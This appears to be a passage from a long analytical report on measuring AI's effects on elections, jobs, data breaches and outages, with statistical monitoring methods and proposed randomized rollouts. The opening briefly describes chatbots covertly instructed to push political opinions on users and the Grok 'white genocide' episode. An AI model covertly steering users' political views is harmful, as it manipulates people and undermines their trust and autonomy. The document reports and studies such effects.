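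A company that wanted a larger effect could instruct its chatbot to argue harder or more often, but users would probably notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press reported it within days. Even the restrained instruction in the experiment led people to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it.

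The experiment could overstate or understate how much chatbots shift opinions. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which opinions should move easily, so ordinary use might have a smaller effect. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, which could have put them on their guard.

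The 21-point effect also needs caution because the researchers measured it only minutes after the open conversation. They cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, and nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have remained by then. In an earlier test about social media on the same platform, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations shrank to 0.101 after three weeks, about 60 percent of its original size.

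### From opinions to votes

Opinions about basic income are easier to change than preferences for a presidential candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change candidate preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at around 10 points.

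A 3.9-point move on a preference scale does not mean that 3.9 percent of votes changed, because someone whose liking for Harris rises from 10 to 14 would still vote for Trump. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the result may not carry over to a real campaign.

Voting is also an action, and people's opinions may not predict it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, by entering their names and email addresses on a separate website. In the larger of two experiments, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral.

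The chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects across 15 versions was 0.05. Giving people facts was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. The chatbots changed the opinions of people who disagreed with a petition, but mostly got signatures from people who already agreed with it. The equivalent in an election would be getting a party's own supporters to vote, which an experiment that measures only opinions would miss. But signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is much easier than going to a polling station, so the 19.7-point effect on signing is weak evidence about turnout.

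Another question is what a campaign would have done without AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate set of experiments comparing AI with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage without those limits seems to come from writing more, since it wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54.

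If a campaign would otherwise have used those debaters, AI accounts for 4.6 of the 12.9 points, a little over a third. But campaigns cannot hire champion debaters by the million. Most voters would otherwise get a leaflet or no contact at all, and in that case AI would account for most or all of the effect.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to the chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional methods. For the same money, a campaign using AI would persuade 1.4 to 2.1 times as many voters. This advantage is much smaller than the conversations alone would suggest, because campaigns have to pay to get people's attention with either method.

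### A worked example for the 2026 midterms

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), published before the November congressional elections, 21 percent of the Americans surveyed said they had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. The calculation below treats that as the share reached and uses the two effects that Velez and colleagues measured.

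| Assumed effect on each person reached | Shift in vote share | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One open persuasive conversation, 21 points | 0.21 × 21 ≈ 4.4 points | 3.5 to 5.2 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument, 1 point | 0.21 × 1 ≈ 0.2 points | −0.3 to 0.8 |

The 4.4 points is an upper limit for this group of users. To reach it, every one of them would have to talk with a chatbot set up to persuade them, and all the chatbots would have to argue for the same side. Voters would also have to be as easy to persuade about candidates as about basic income, and the election would have to take place the same day as the conversations. If only 60 percent of the effect remained after three weeks, as in the social media test, 4.4 points would become 2.6. The effect would be smaller still because some of the 21 percent only planned to use AI and some did not vote.

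The 0.2-point figure doesn't forecast what a company could do in secret, because 21 percent may be the wrong reach. The covert effect applies to everyone who regularly uses the chatbot, whether or not they ask about politics. If 60 percent of voters used one company's chatbot (an invented figure), the shift would be 0.6 points, enough to decide a close race. The effect would presumably be smaller for people who have fewer than ten conversations a week with it.

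The candidate experiment gives a figure between the two and shows how opposing shifts partly cancel. Suppose half of the 21 percent support each side, and everyone talks to a chatbot that argues for the other. If points on the preference scale counted as votes, a generous assumption, Harris would gain 0.105 × 3.9 ≈ 0.41 points and Trump 0.105 × 1.5 ≈ 0.16, for a net shift of about 0.25 points.

All of these calculations assume that someone is trying to persuade. Most people who ask a chatbot about a ballot measure are using a model that its maker has not told to take sides. The model may still influence them through the facts it selects, but neither effect in the table measures that.

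### What people did with chatbots before the vote

Conversations about the midterms were rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. In about 0.01 percent, users asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own platform, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.7 percent) concerned the midterms.

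This is consistent with the 21 percent in the poll, because a small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. If each conversation had a 0.51 percent chance of touching on the election, someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would have a 34 percent chance of at least one that did (1 − 0.9949⁸⁰). Political conversations cluster among people interested in politics, so the chance for a typical user is lower.

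Chatbots can also affect an election by getting practical information wrong. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14 percent of the answers about how to vote in October were wrong or out of date. Someone who gets the wrong deadline may not vote at all, and persuasion experiments would not measure that effect. The test does not show how many people received a wrong answer and acted on it.

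Campaigns and their supporters also used AI to make material. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to create election information as well as to find it. Some of this material reaches people who never use a chatbot, so the 21 percent figure does not account for it.

### Were the fears overstated?

Before 2024, when almost half the world's population could vote in national elections, commentators predicted a flood of convincing AI-generated fakes. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that AI mattered far less than familiar influences, such as politicians who were willing to lie.

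Their main reason is that mass persuasion rarely works, whatever the technology. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the effect on turnout was tiny. Candidates and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the American elections of 2024. If this much spending and repetition has so little effect, making messages cheaper should not add much.

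The weak point of the argument is that advertisements, unlike chatbots, cannot respond to what a voter says. An open conversation with a chatbot changes minds far more than the advertisements in those experiments did, so past failures are a poor guide to how such a conversation affects the people who have one, though a better guide to how few people will choose to. Few voters want to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot about tax policy. This may change if people come to rely on chatbots for most of what they read, and Linzer and Harper (2025) warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the calm of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

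How people used AI in 2024 also supports Simon and Altay up to a point. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants, for *Generative Propaganda*. Most of the fact-checkers and officials had expected fakes that smeared candidates but saw relatively few. Indian consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious, partly because deceiving voters could get them into legal trouble. The fakes that interviewees caught are the easiest to count, though, and counting them would not measure how many votes changed.

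### Effects on what everyone talks about

The Taiwanese interviewees worried less about individual fakes than about efforts to make an opinion look more common than it is. AI can help by rewording one message hundreds of times, so that each copy seems to come from a different person and spam filters do not recognise it. Readers who don't believe any of the posts can still conclude that many other people do.

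An experiment that compares individuals can miss this kind of effect entirely. Suppose AI-written posts make immigration the main subject of a campaign, because journalists see them and start asking candidates about it, and one party gains 2 points as a result. Researchers hide the posts from a random half of voters, but both halves still watch the same debates and read the same newspapers. Both halves move by 2 points, so the entire effect is in the missing intercept and the experiment shows no difference between them.

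It also weakens some of the evidence that campaigns have little influence. Simon and Altay cite an experiment that removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on their turnout or their views of the candidates. Everyone else's feeds still had the advertisements, so the experiment estimates the effect on one person of no longer seeing them while the campaign around that person stays the same.

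The same problem arises with trust. If news of convincing fakes makes people doubt genuine recordings, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. De Nadal and Jančárik mention this "liar's dividend" and add that a politician can also spread a fake while claiming to believe it, as Harabin and Marček may have done. Both effects could occur without changing any votes on election day. They would build up across a whole country over several elections, so researchers could compare that country only with others whose politics differ.

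Trust can fall for many reasons, so the fact that AI could have a hidden effect is not evidence that it has had one. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before anyone heard the recording. Warnings about AI could themselves reduce trust. A Slovak who read that a deepfake had decided the election had a new reason to doubt the result, even though the votes give little support to that claim.

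## How early monitoring bodies can detect harm

A false warning about AI can do damage, as the stories about a deepfake deciding Slovakia's election may have done. A late warning is harmful too, because beginners whom nobody hired in 2024 have by then missed two years of training. Organisations that try to spot harm from AI while it is still growing include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each collects one kind of record and will miss any harm that doesn't show up in it, however often it checks.

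### Incidents and layoff announcements

The OECD runs an online monitor of AI incidents, compiled from news articles. One entry, *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns*, covers fake videos of candidates, notably from the National Republican Senatorial Committee. The entry states that the videos are eroding voters' trust, and it is classified as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm has supposedly already happened. Both the summary and this classification are labeled as AI-generated. The entry is not based on any measurement of trust, so it shows that a campaign used AI in an objectionable way but only assumes the effect on voters.

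A list of incidents compiled from news reports can be updated quickly, and could have included the Slovak recording within a day or two. But the number of entries also depends on how many journalists write about AI, so a rising count may only reflect growing interest. The list misses harms that involve no event, such as a company not advertising a job, because newspapers don't report them.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers, counts the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 28 percent of these to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). That was 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*,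 2026).

Monthly counts of job cuts that employers attribute to AI vary too much for one month to mean much. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) counted 6,280 such cuts in November 2025, and the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) counted only 142 the next month. A few large companies can cause such swings, partly because the counts include plans that stretch over years. Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Including such plans gives some early warning, since the jobs still exist, but the company may change its plans before 2030.

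AI was blamed for 21 percent of announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from about 5 percent in the same months of 2025. The share rose partly because total announced cuts fell by 41 percent. More than half of that drop came from the government sector, where mass layoffs had raised the 2025 total. But the number of cuts blamed on AI also rose, by 160 percent.

Employers may not give the true reason for layoffs. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the consultancy Oxford Economics, like Brookings, suspects some firms of blaming AI for layoffs that really follow from over-hiring. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file legally required notices of mass layoffs to tick a box if technological innovation or automation contributed. Yet none of the more than 160 companies that filed in a little over a year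 ticked it for AI or any other automation, according to the National Law Review.

The two counts cover different layoffs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between tens of thousands and zero. Executives can benefit from a public statement, but ticking a box on a government form brings them no benefit and may invite questions. Neither source counts jobs that employers left unfilled, which is mostly how young workers lost out in the payroll records.

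### Official statistics and the payroll dashboard

Official surveys avoid the problem of motives because interviewers ask people whether they have work and leave the cause to researchers. But these surveys can miss small effects. The gap in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and unexposed workers has to reach about half a percentage point before the Current Population Survey would reliably show it.

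Changes to the surveys can also look like changes in the world. According to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*, the Census Bureau adjusted how it asks businesses about AI, and the share that reported using it rose sharply. An analyst who missed the change would have concluded that adoption surged that month. Asking a random half of the firms the old question and the other half the new one for a few months would measure how much the new question changed the answers.

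The fastest source on young workers is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, introduced in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). It turns the study of ADP payroll records into a monthly series. The June 2026 release covered 25,000 firms up to April, a delay of about two months. The lab offers the dashboard as a source of possible early signals, not as a picture of the whole labour market. The dashboard includes only firms with records for the full five years, so it omits new companies. If AI start-ups were hiring the graduates that older firms turned away, the dashboard would show the drop in hiring at older firms but not the new jobs at start-ups.

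The lab also tracks 12 national indicators for signs of "takeoff", meaning explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, it saw no evidence in seven, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. One of the two is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of buildings, machines and software instead of workers. But the lab describes this as a long-running upward trend. Because the rise began well before ChatGPT, it may have other causes, as with a pre-trend in a difference-in-differences analysis, so "strong evidence" is a generous label.

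### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies on companies to report harm. It defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

Makers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, must report such incidents. But the EU has postponed most of the rules for these systems. The European Parliament adopted the changes in June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval the same month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The deadlines are now December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for others (Mills,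 *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks Brussels has only gained time. Few reports about high-risk systems are likely before the new dates.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which has applied since August 2025, but its boundaries are unclear. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a filing that the EU AI Act may not have required. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. While companies differ over what they must report, a rise in the number of reports could come from more harm or from companies filing more reports as a precaution.

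Even a perfect reporting system would miss the fall in hiring of young workers, because no product malfunctioned and no company could know that its own unfilled posts were part of a national pattern.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request unpublished data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or the media. The right covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A researcher could in principle ask Google which searches showed an AI summary, a record that outside studies of the clicks websites lose to these summaries have lacked. The right doesn't cover payroll companies or firms that sell AI tools to businesses, so it would not help anyone link employers' use of AI to their hiring.

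### How long one decline took to surface

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2024 | The gap for exposed young workers becomes statistically significant in within-firm estimates that economists calculated later |
| August 2025 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish their first estimate, using payrolls up to July |
| October 2025 | A government shutdown stops the Current Population Survey's interviews |
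| 2026 | Tucker examines the pattern in Census Bureau records |
| June 2026 | Stanford starts publishing the gap every month |
| August 2026 | The within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs shrinks to about 5 percent and loses significance |

The first publication came 8 to 19 months after the gap became significant in 2024. Little of that delay came from slow data, because the August paper included July's payrolls. ADP had the records all along, and most of the delay was the time before someone with access looked for the gap. Monthly publication removes most of this delay for the one pattern the dashboard tracks.

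The 2024 date is a best case, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it by running the regression on data up to October 2025. In 2024, nobody knew that workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations were the group to watch. An organisation that had raised the alarm then would also have found its warning harder to defend later, because the estimate for that group has become much smaller.

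Independent confirmation took longer, and the shutdown made it harder. The official jobs report for September 2025 was about seven weeks late, coming out on 20 November according to a 2025 report on AI and jobs by Rep. Foushee's office. The October interviews never took place. Economists calculate the chance of finding a job from interviews with the same people in consecutive months, so they cannot observe moves from September to October or from October to November, two of the year's twelve month-to-month changes. Kaymak's finding about exposed workers concerned this job-finding measure.

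Maxim Massenkoff, one of the economists behind Anthropic's unemployment tracker, told Axios that the effects of Chinese imports took years to appear clearly in the data, and he expects AI's effects to be slow to appear as well.

### Forty series and two real harms

An organisation that wants to be early will watch many things at once, such as hiring in different occupations, visits to news sites, exam results and reports of fraud. Take 40 such series, and let AI be harming two of them. The organisation tests each one at the usual 5 percent level and has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real harm. At each look, it should then expect

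true alarms = 2 × 0.80 = 1.6

false alarms = 38 × 0.05 = 1.9.

Because harmless series far outnumber harmful ones, more than half of the alarms would be false even though every test meets the ordinary scientific standard.

Monitors can reduce false alarms by using a stricter test. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by the 40 series gives 0.125 percent, which cuts the expected false alarms to about 0.05. But the chance of detecting a real harm falls from 80 to about 34 percent, and restoring it to 80 percent would take roughly twice as much data, which usually means waiting longer.

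Checking each alarm in a second source often takes fewer resources. If the second source has the same error rate and power, about 1.3 true alarms and 0.1 false ones should pass both tests. This works only if the two sources have unrelated errors. Payroll and Census records have different sampling errors, but a hiring freeze caused by interest rates would appear in both.

Statistical thresholds cannot protect against that kind of error, because the 5 percent rate assumes that the analyst knows how a series would have behaved without AI, apart from random noise. Meng and Chen's comparison of young and older workers in exposed industries shows gaps in 2001 and 2008–09 about as large as the recent one. A monitor built on that measure would have raised two false alarms about generative AI before the technology existed. Running a proposed alarm on data from before 2022 gives a more realistic error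 rate than the formula does. Ibrahim and Zaki ran a similar test with 66 imaginary launches of ChatGPT.

### Looking again every month

Testing a series repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Someone who tests a harmless series ten times at the 5 percent level, with fresh data each time, has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If each test instead adds an equal batch of new data to the old, the tests overlap and the chance falls to about 19 percent. At that rate, about seven of the 38 harmless series would produce false alarms, compared with at most two true alarms.

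Medical researchers met this problem long ago, because doctors want to stop a trial early if a drug is killing patients. They fixed the number of looks at the data in advance and divided the permitted false-alarm rate among them. With ten looks, testing at 0.5 percent each time keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5 percent. That is stricter than necessary, because each look reuses the data from earlier ones and false alarms therefore tend to coincide. A rule that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977 allows about 1.06 percent at each of ten looks. At a look where an ordinary 5 percent test would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm, Pocock's has about 60 percent.

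Monitoring AI has no natural end point, so monitoring bodies can use statistical tests that stay valid however long they run. For example, a monthly hiring figure might fall below its forecast half the time if AI does no harm and three quarters of the time if it does. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 after each month below the forecast, and by 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 after each month that is not. The analyst raises the alarm when the score reaches 20.

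If AI is harmless, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even after decades of monthly checks. Forty such series would produce at most 1.9 false alarms in total on average, instead of 1.9 at every check. Eight bad months in a row would raise the score to about 26 (1.5⁸) and set off the alarm. With the usual mix of good and bad months, a real harm of this size would take about two years to set it off. These calculations assume that the months are independent and the forecast is correct, and neither is quite true for employment.

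All of these methods require the organisation to decide beforehand what to measure. An analyst who can choose among age groups, exposure scores and starting dates after seeing the results is in effect running many tests but counting only one. A government that had tied retraining money to "the ADP gap" would not have known which number to use when the ADP study's headline figure changed from a within-firm regression to a simple ratio.

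The right threshold also depends on what an alarm leads to. One true alarm in three is a good rate if an alarm only prompts an agency to spend a few weeks checking, but not if it triggers a ban or a tax.

### Japan's data breaches

Statistical noise played little part in two alarms in the autumn of 2026. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, which requires companies to report leaks of personal data, published monthly counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a note on breaches caused by unauthorised access.

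| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October, to the 16th | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate rose fivefold in October, a change obvious without a statistical test. The earlier months are a better test of a monitor. The average for April to June was 171. If reports arrived independently, the standard deviation of the monthly count would be about 13, and July's 212 would already be three standard deviations above average. But reports are not independent, because a company and its contractor may both report the same breach, as the Commission notes. If each attack produced three reports on average (an invented figure), the standard deviation would be about 23, and July would be unremarkable. September's count would be clearly abnormal under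 either assumption. The Commission had these counts as they came in, but *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) reports that it was releasing such statistics for the first time.

The counts are based on when companies reported breaches, so the attacks may have happened earlier. A government minister warned the public about the leaks on 6 October, and the government warned businesses on 9 October, as ScanNetSecurity reported in *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Both dates fall within the 16 days. Some companies probably searched their systems because of the warnings and found older break-ins. The number of people affected was still unknown in 197 of October's 830 cases, compared with 5 of 166 in April, which suggests many companies reported breaches before they had finished investigating.

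A single attack can also produce many reports. On 13 November, hackers broke into KARTE, a customer-data service, and the breach affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If every one of them filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the 2,094 from April to mid-October. The same article cites a private survey that counts cases instead of reports, and it found 52 cases at cloud service providers in November, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. So the rise is real, though the reports may exaggerate its size.

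How much AI contributed is much less certain. Nippon.com says that many breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that attackers used AI to look for targets and break in, ScanNetSecurity reports. This fits the pattern of attacks, in which hackers searched public websites exhaustively and took personal data within a fairly short time. But neither Nippon.com nor the office gives AI's share of the breaches, and ordinary scanning software also searches websites exhaustively.

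The share of attacks that used AI is not the share that happened because of AI. If hackers used AI in 80 percent of attacks, but would have carried out three quarters of those with older tools, only 20 percent of the attacks happened because of AI. Investigators could estimate the share that used AI to within about ten percentage points by drawing 100 attacks at random and examining the server logs closely for signs of AI agents. They could not rely on companies that come forward, since those with good logs may differ from the rest. Estimating the share that happened because of AI also requires a judgement about what the hackers would have done without it, which server logs do not record.

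### A week of outages

The other alarm was a cluster of failures in the United States between 11 and 17 November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), lists failures affecting Microsoft's email and office software, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic network, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The air traffic failure led to the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years.

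Seven failures in seven days can happen by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that outages big enough to make the news occur at random, three a week on average. About 3 percent of weeks would then have seven or more, and more than four years in five would include at least one such week. News coverage also makes the failures look connected, because a sign-in problem at a hotel chain is more newsworthy a few days after planes stopped flying. Judging whether the cluster was unusual would require a count of similar failures in ordinary weeks, made by the same rules.

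The evidence suggests that the outages had separate causes. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer and said AI was not responsible. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them.

One of them does have a plausible connection with AI. Researchers had used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up after this patching. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance, which is compatible with his account.

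If Clayton is right, the NSA's outage would probably not have happened that day without AI. That alone doesn't show that AI did harm, because without AI the flaws would still have been in the software, and a hacker might have found them first. Judging the harm means comparing an outage on 17 November with an unknown chance of a break-in later. An incident list would include the outage but not the break-in that the repair may have prevented. Any monitor that counts events has the same bias, which makes defensive uses of AI look worse than they are.

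### Designs that have to start with the release

Neither alarm had a comparison group, and nobody can create one afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the same problem about jobs, since no experiment compares a world with AI to one without it. AI companies could run small parts of that experiment whenever they release a product.

The simplest method is a staggered release in random order. Say a company has a new AI agent that does routine accounting, and 12,000 firms want it. The company admits 1,000 randomly chosen firms a month. After six months, half the firms have the agent, and chance alone determined which ones. A researcher can compare hiring of junior accountants in the two halves without worrying that growing firms adopted first. GitHub's sales calendar accidentally staggered access to Copilot in a similar way.

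After a year every firm has the agent and the comparison ends, so this design would miss a slow effect like the widening gap in the ADP records. Firms that know their turn is coming may also stop hiring beforehand. A random holdout lasts longer, because the company keeps a small group without the product for, say, two years. The group can be quite small. Assume that 20,000 firms want the agent and that the yearly growth of their junior staff varies between firms with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Holding out 5 percent of them, or 1,000 firms, gives

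standard error = 40 × √(1/1,000 + 1/19,000) ≈ 1.3 points

and so a minimum detectable effect of about 3.6 points. Holding out 10 percent lowers it to about 2.6.

The weak point of a holdout is that the held-out firms can buy a rival's product. If 70 percent of them do, and every firm outside the holdout uses the agent, the two groups differ in AI use by only 30 percentage points, and the measured gap will be about 30 percent of the true effect. A holdout by one company therefore measures what its product adds to a market that already has others. Measuring the effect of AI agents in general would require the main companies to hold out the same firms.

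A company that cannot refuse customers can encourage use at random, for example with the discounts that Chandar suggests. Any firm may buy, but randomly chosen firms get a lower price. If the discount raises adoption by 20 percentage points and lowers junior hiring by 1 percent, the effect on firms that adopted because of it is a 5 percent reduction (1 / 0.20). The same correction applied to Italians who bypassed the ChatGPT ban. Dividing by 0.20 also makes the standard error five times as large, so matching the precision of a full experiment would take 25 times as many firms.

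Usage logs would improve every one of these designs and most non-experimental studies. AI companies know which firms use their products, how much and since when, while payroll companies and tax offices know whom those firms hire. Hardly anyone in the United States has linked these records, and ADP's anonymised data do not allow it. Statistics Denmark shows that a public office can do this kind of matching. Monthly totals for each firm, broken down by type of task, would be enough, without any conversations. The totals should also include the hours that agents work unattended, which surveys of workers leave out. Companies would have to start keeping these totals in a fixed format now, because deleted or redefined logs cannot serve as a baseline later.

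### Secrecy, fairness and self-measurement

Statistical offices already hold confidential tax and payroll records and let approved researchers analyse them without publishing anything about a single firm. A similar arrangement could cover AI usage figures by customer, which AI companies will say are trade secrets, and their customers may agree. It would be harder to let outsiders check the results, because they could not see the data. Giving several competing teams access would help more than giving it to one.

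A lottery that keeps a useful tool from some people can seem unfair. It is least unfair when a company could not serve everyone immediately anyway, since somebody has to wait and drawing lots is no worse than favouring the biggest customers. Consent is a more serious problem. A firm can agree to take part, but the graduates who would have applied there cannot, and they lose out if the agent replaces beginners. They would lose out in an ordinary release too, but nobody would measure the harm. An experiment should at least have a rule for stopping early if harm becomes clear, and the sequential tests described earlier provide one.

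Spillovers can bias experiments as much as other comparisons, since firms with the agent may take customers from firms without it. To measure spillovers, the company can randomise in two steps. It first assigns each city at random to a low share, where 20 percent of applicant firms get the agent, or a high share, where 80 percent do. It then randomly picks the firms within each city. If firms without the agent do worse in high-share cities than in low-share ones, the difference is a measure of the spillover. These estimates are imprecise because there are far fewer cities than firms. The design would also miss effects that spread across the whole country through interest rates or national prices.

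Who does the measuring also matters. Anthropic set up its unemployment tracker before any clear effect had appeared, which is the right time, and its economists published a method that others have since rerun. But the company also chooses the exposure score and owns the usage data behind it, and Yin and Ogut found that the choice of data can reverse the result. A developer's interests could bias the results in either direction, since small effects help keep regulators calm and large ones suggest to investors that the product works.

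Putting a public body in charge of a few steps would remove most of this worry. It could randomly set the order in which firms get the product, keep the list of which firms got it, register the outcome and the threshold before the release, and publish the result whatever it was. The developer would still have to build the random order into the release and hand over the logs, and at present no law in the United States or Europe clearly requires this.
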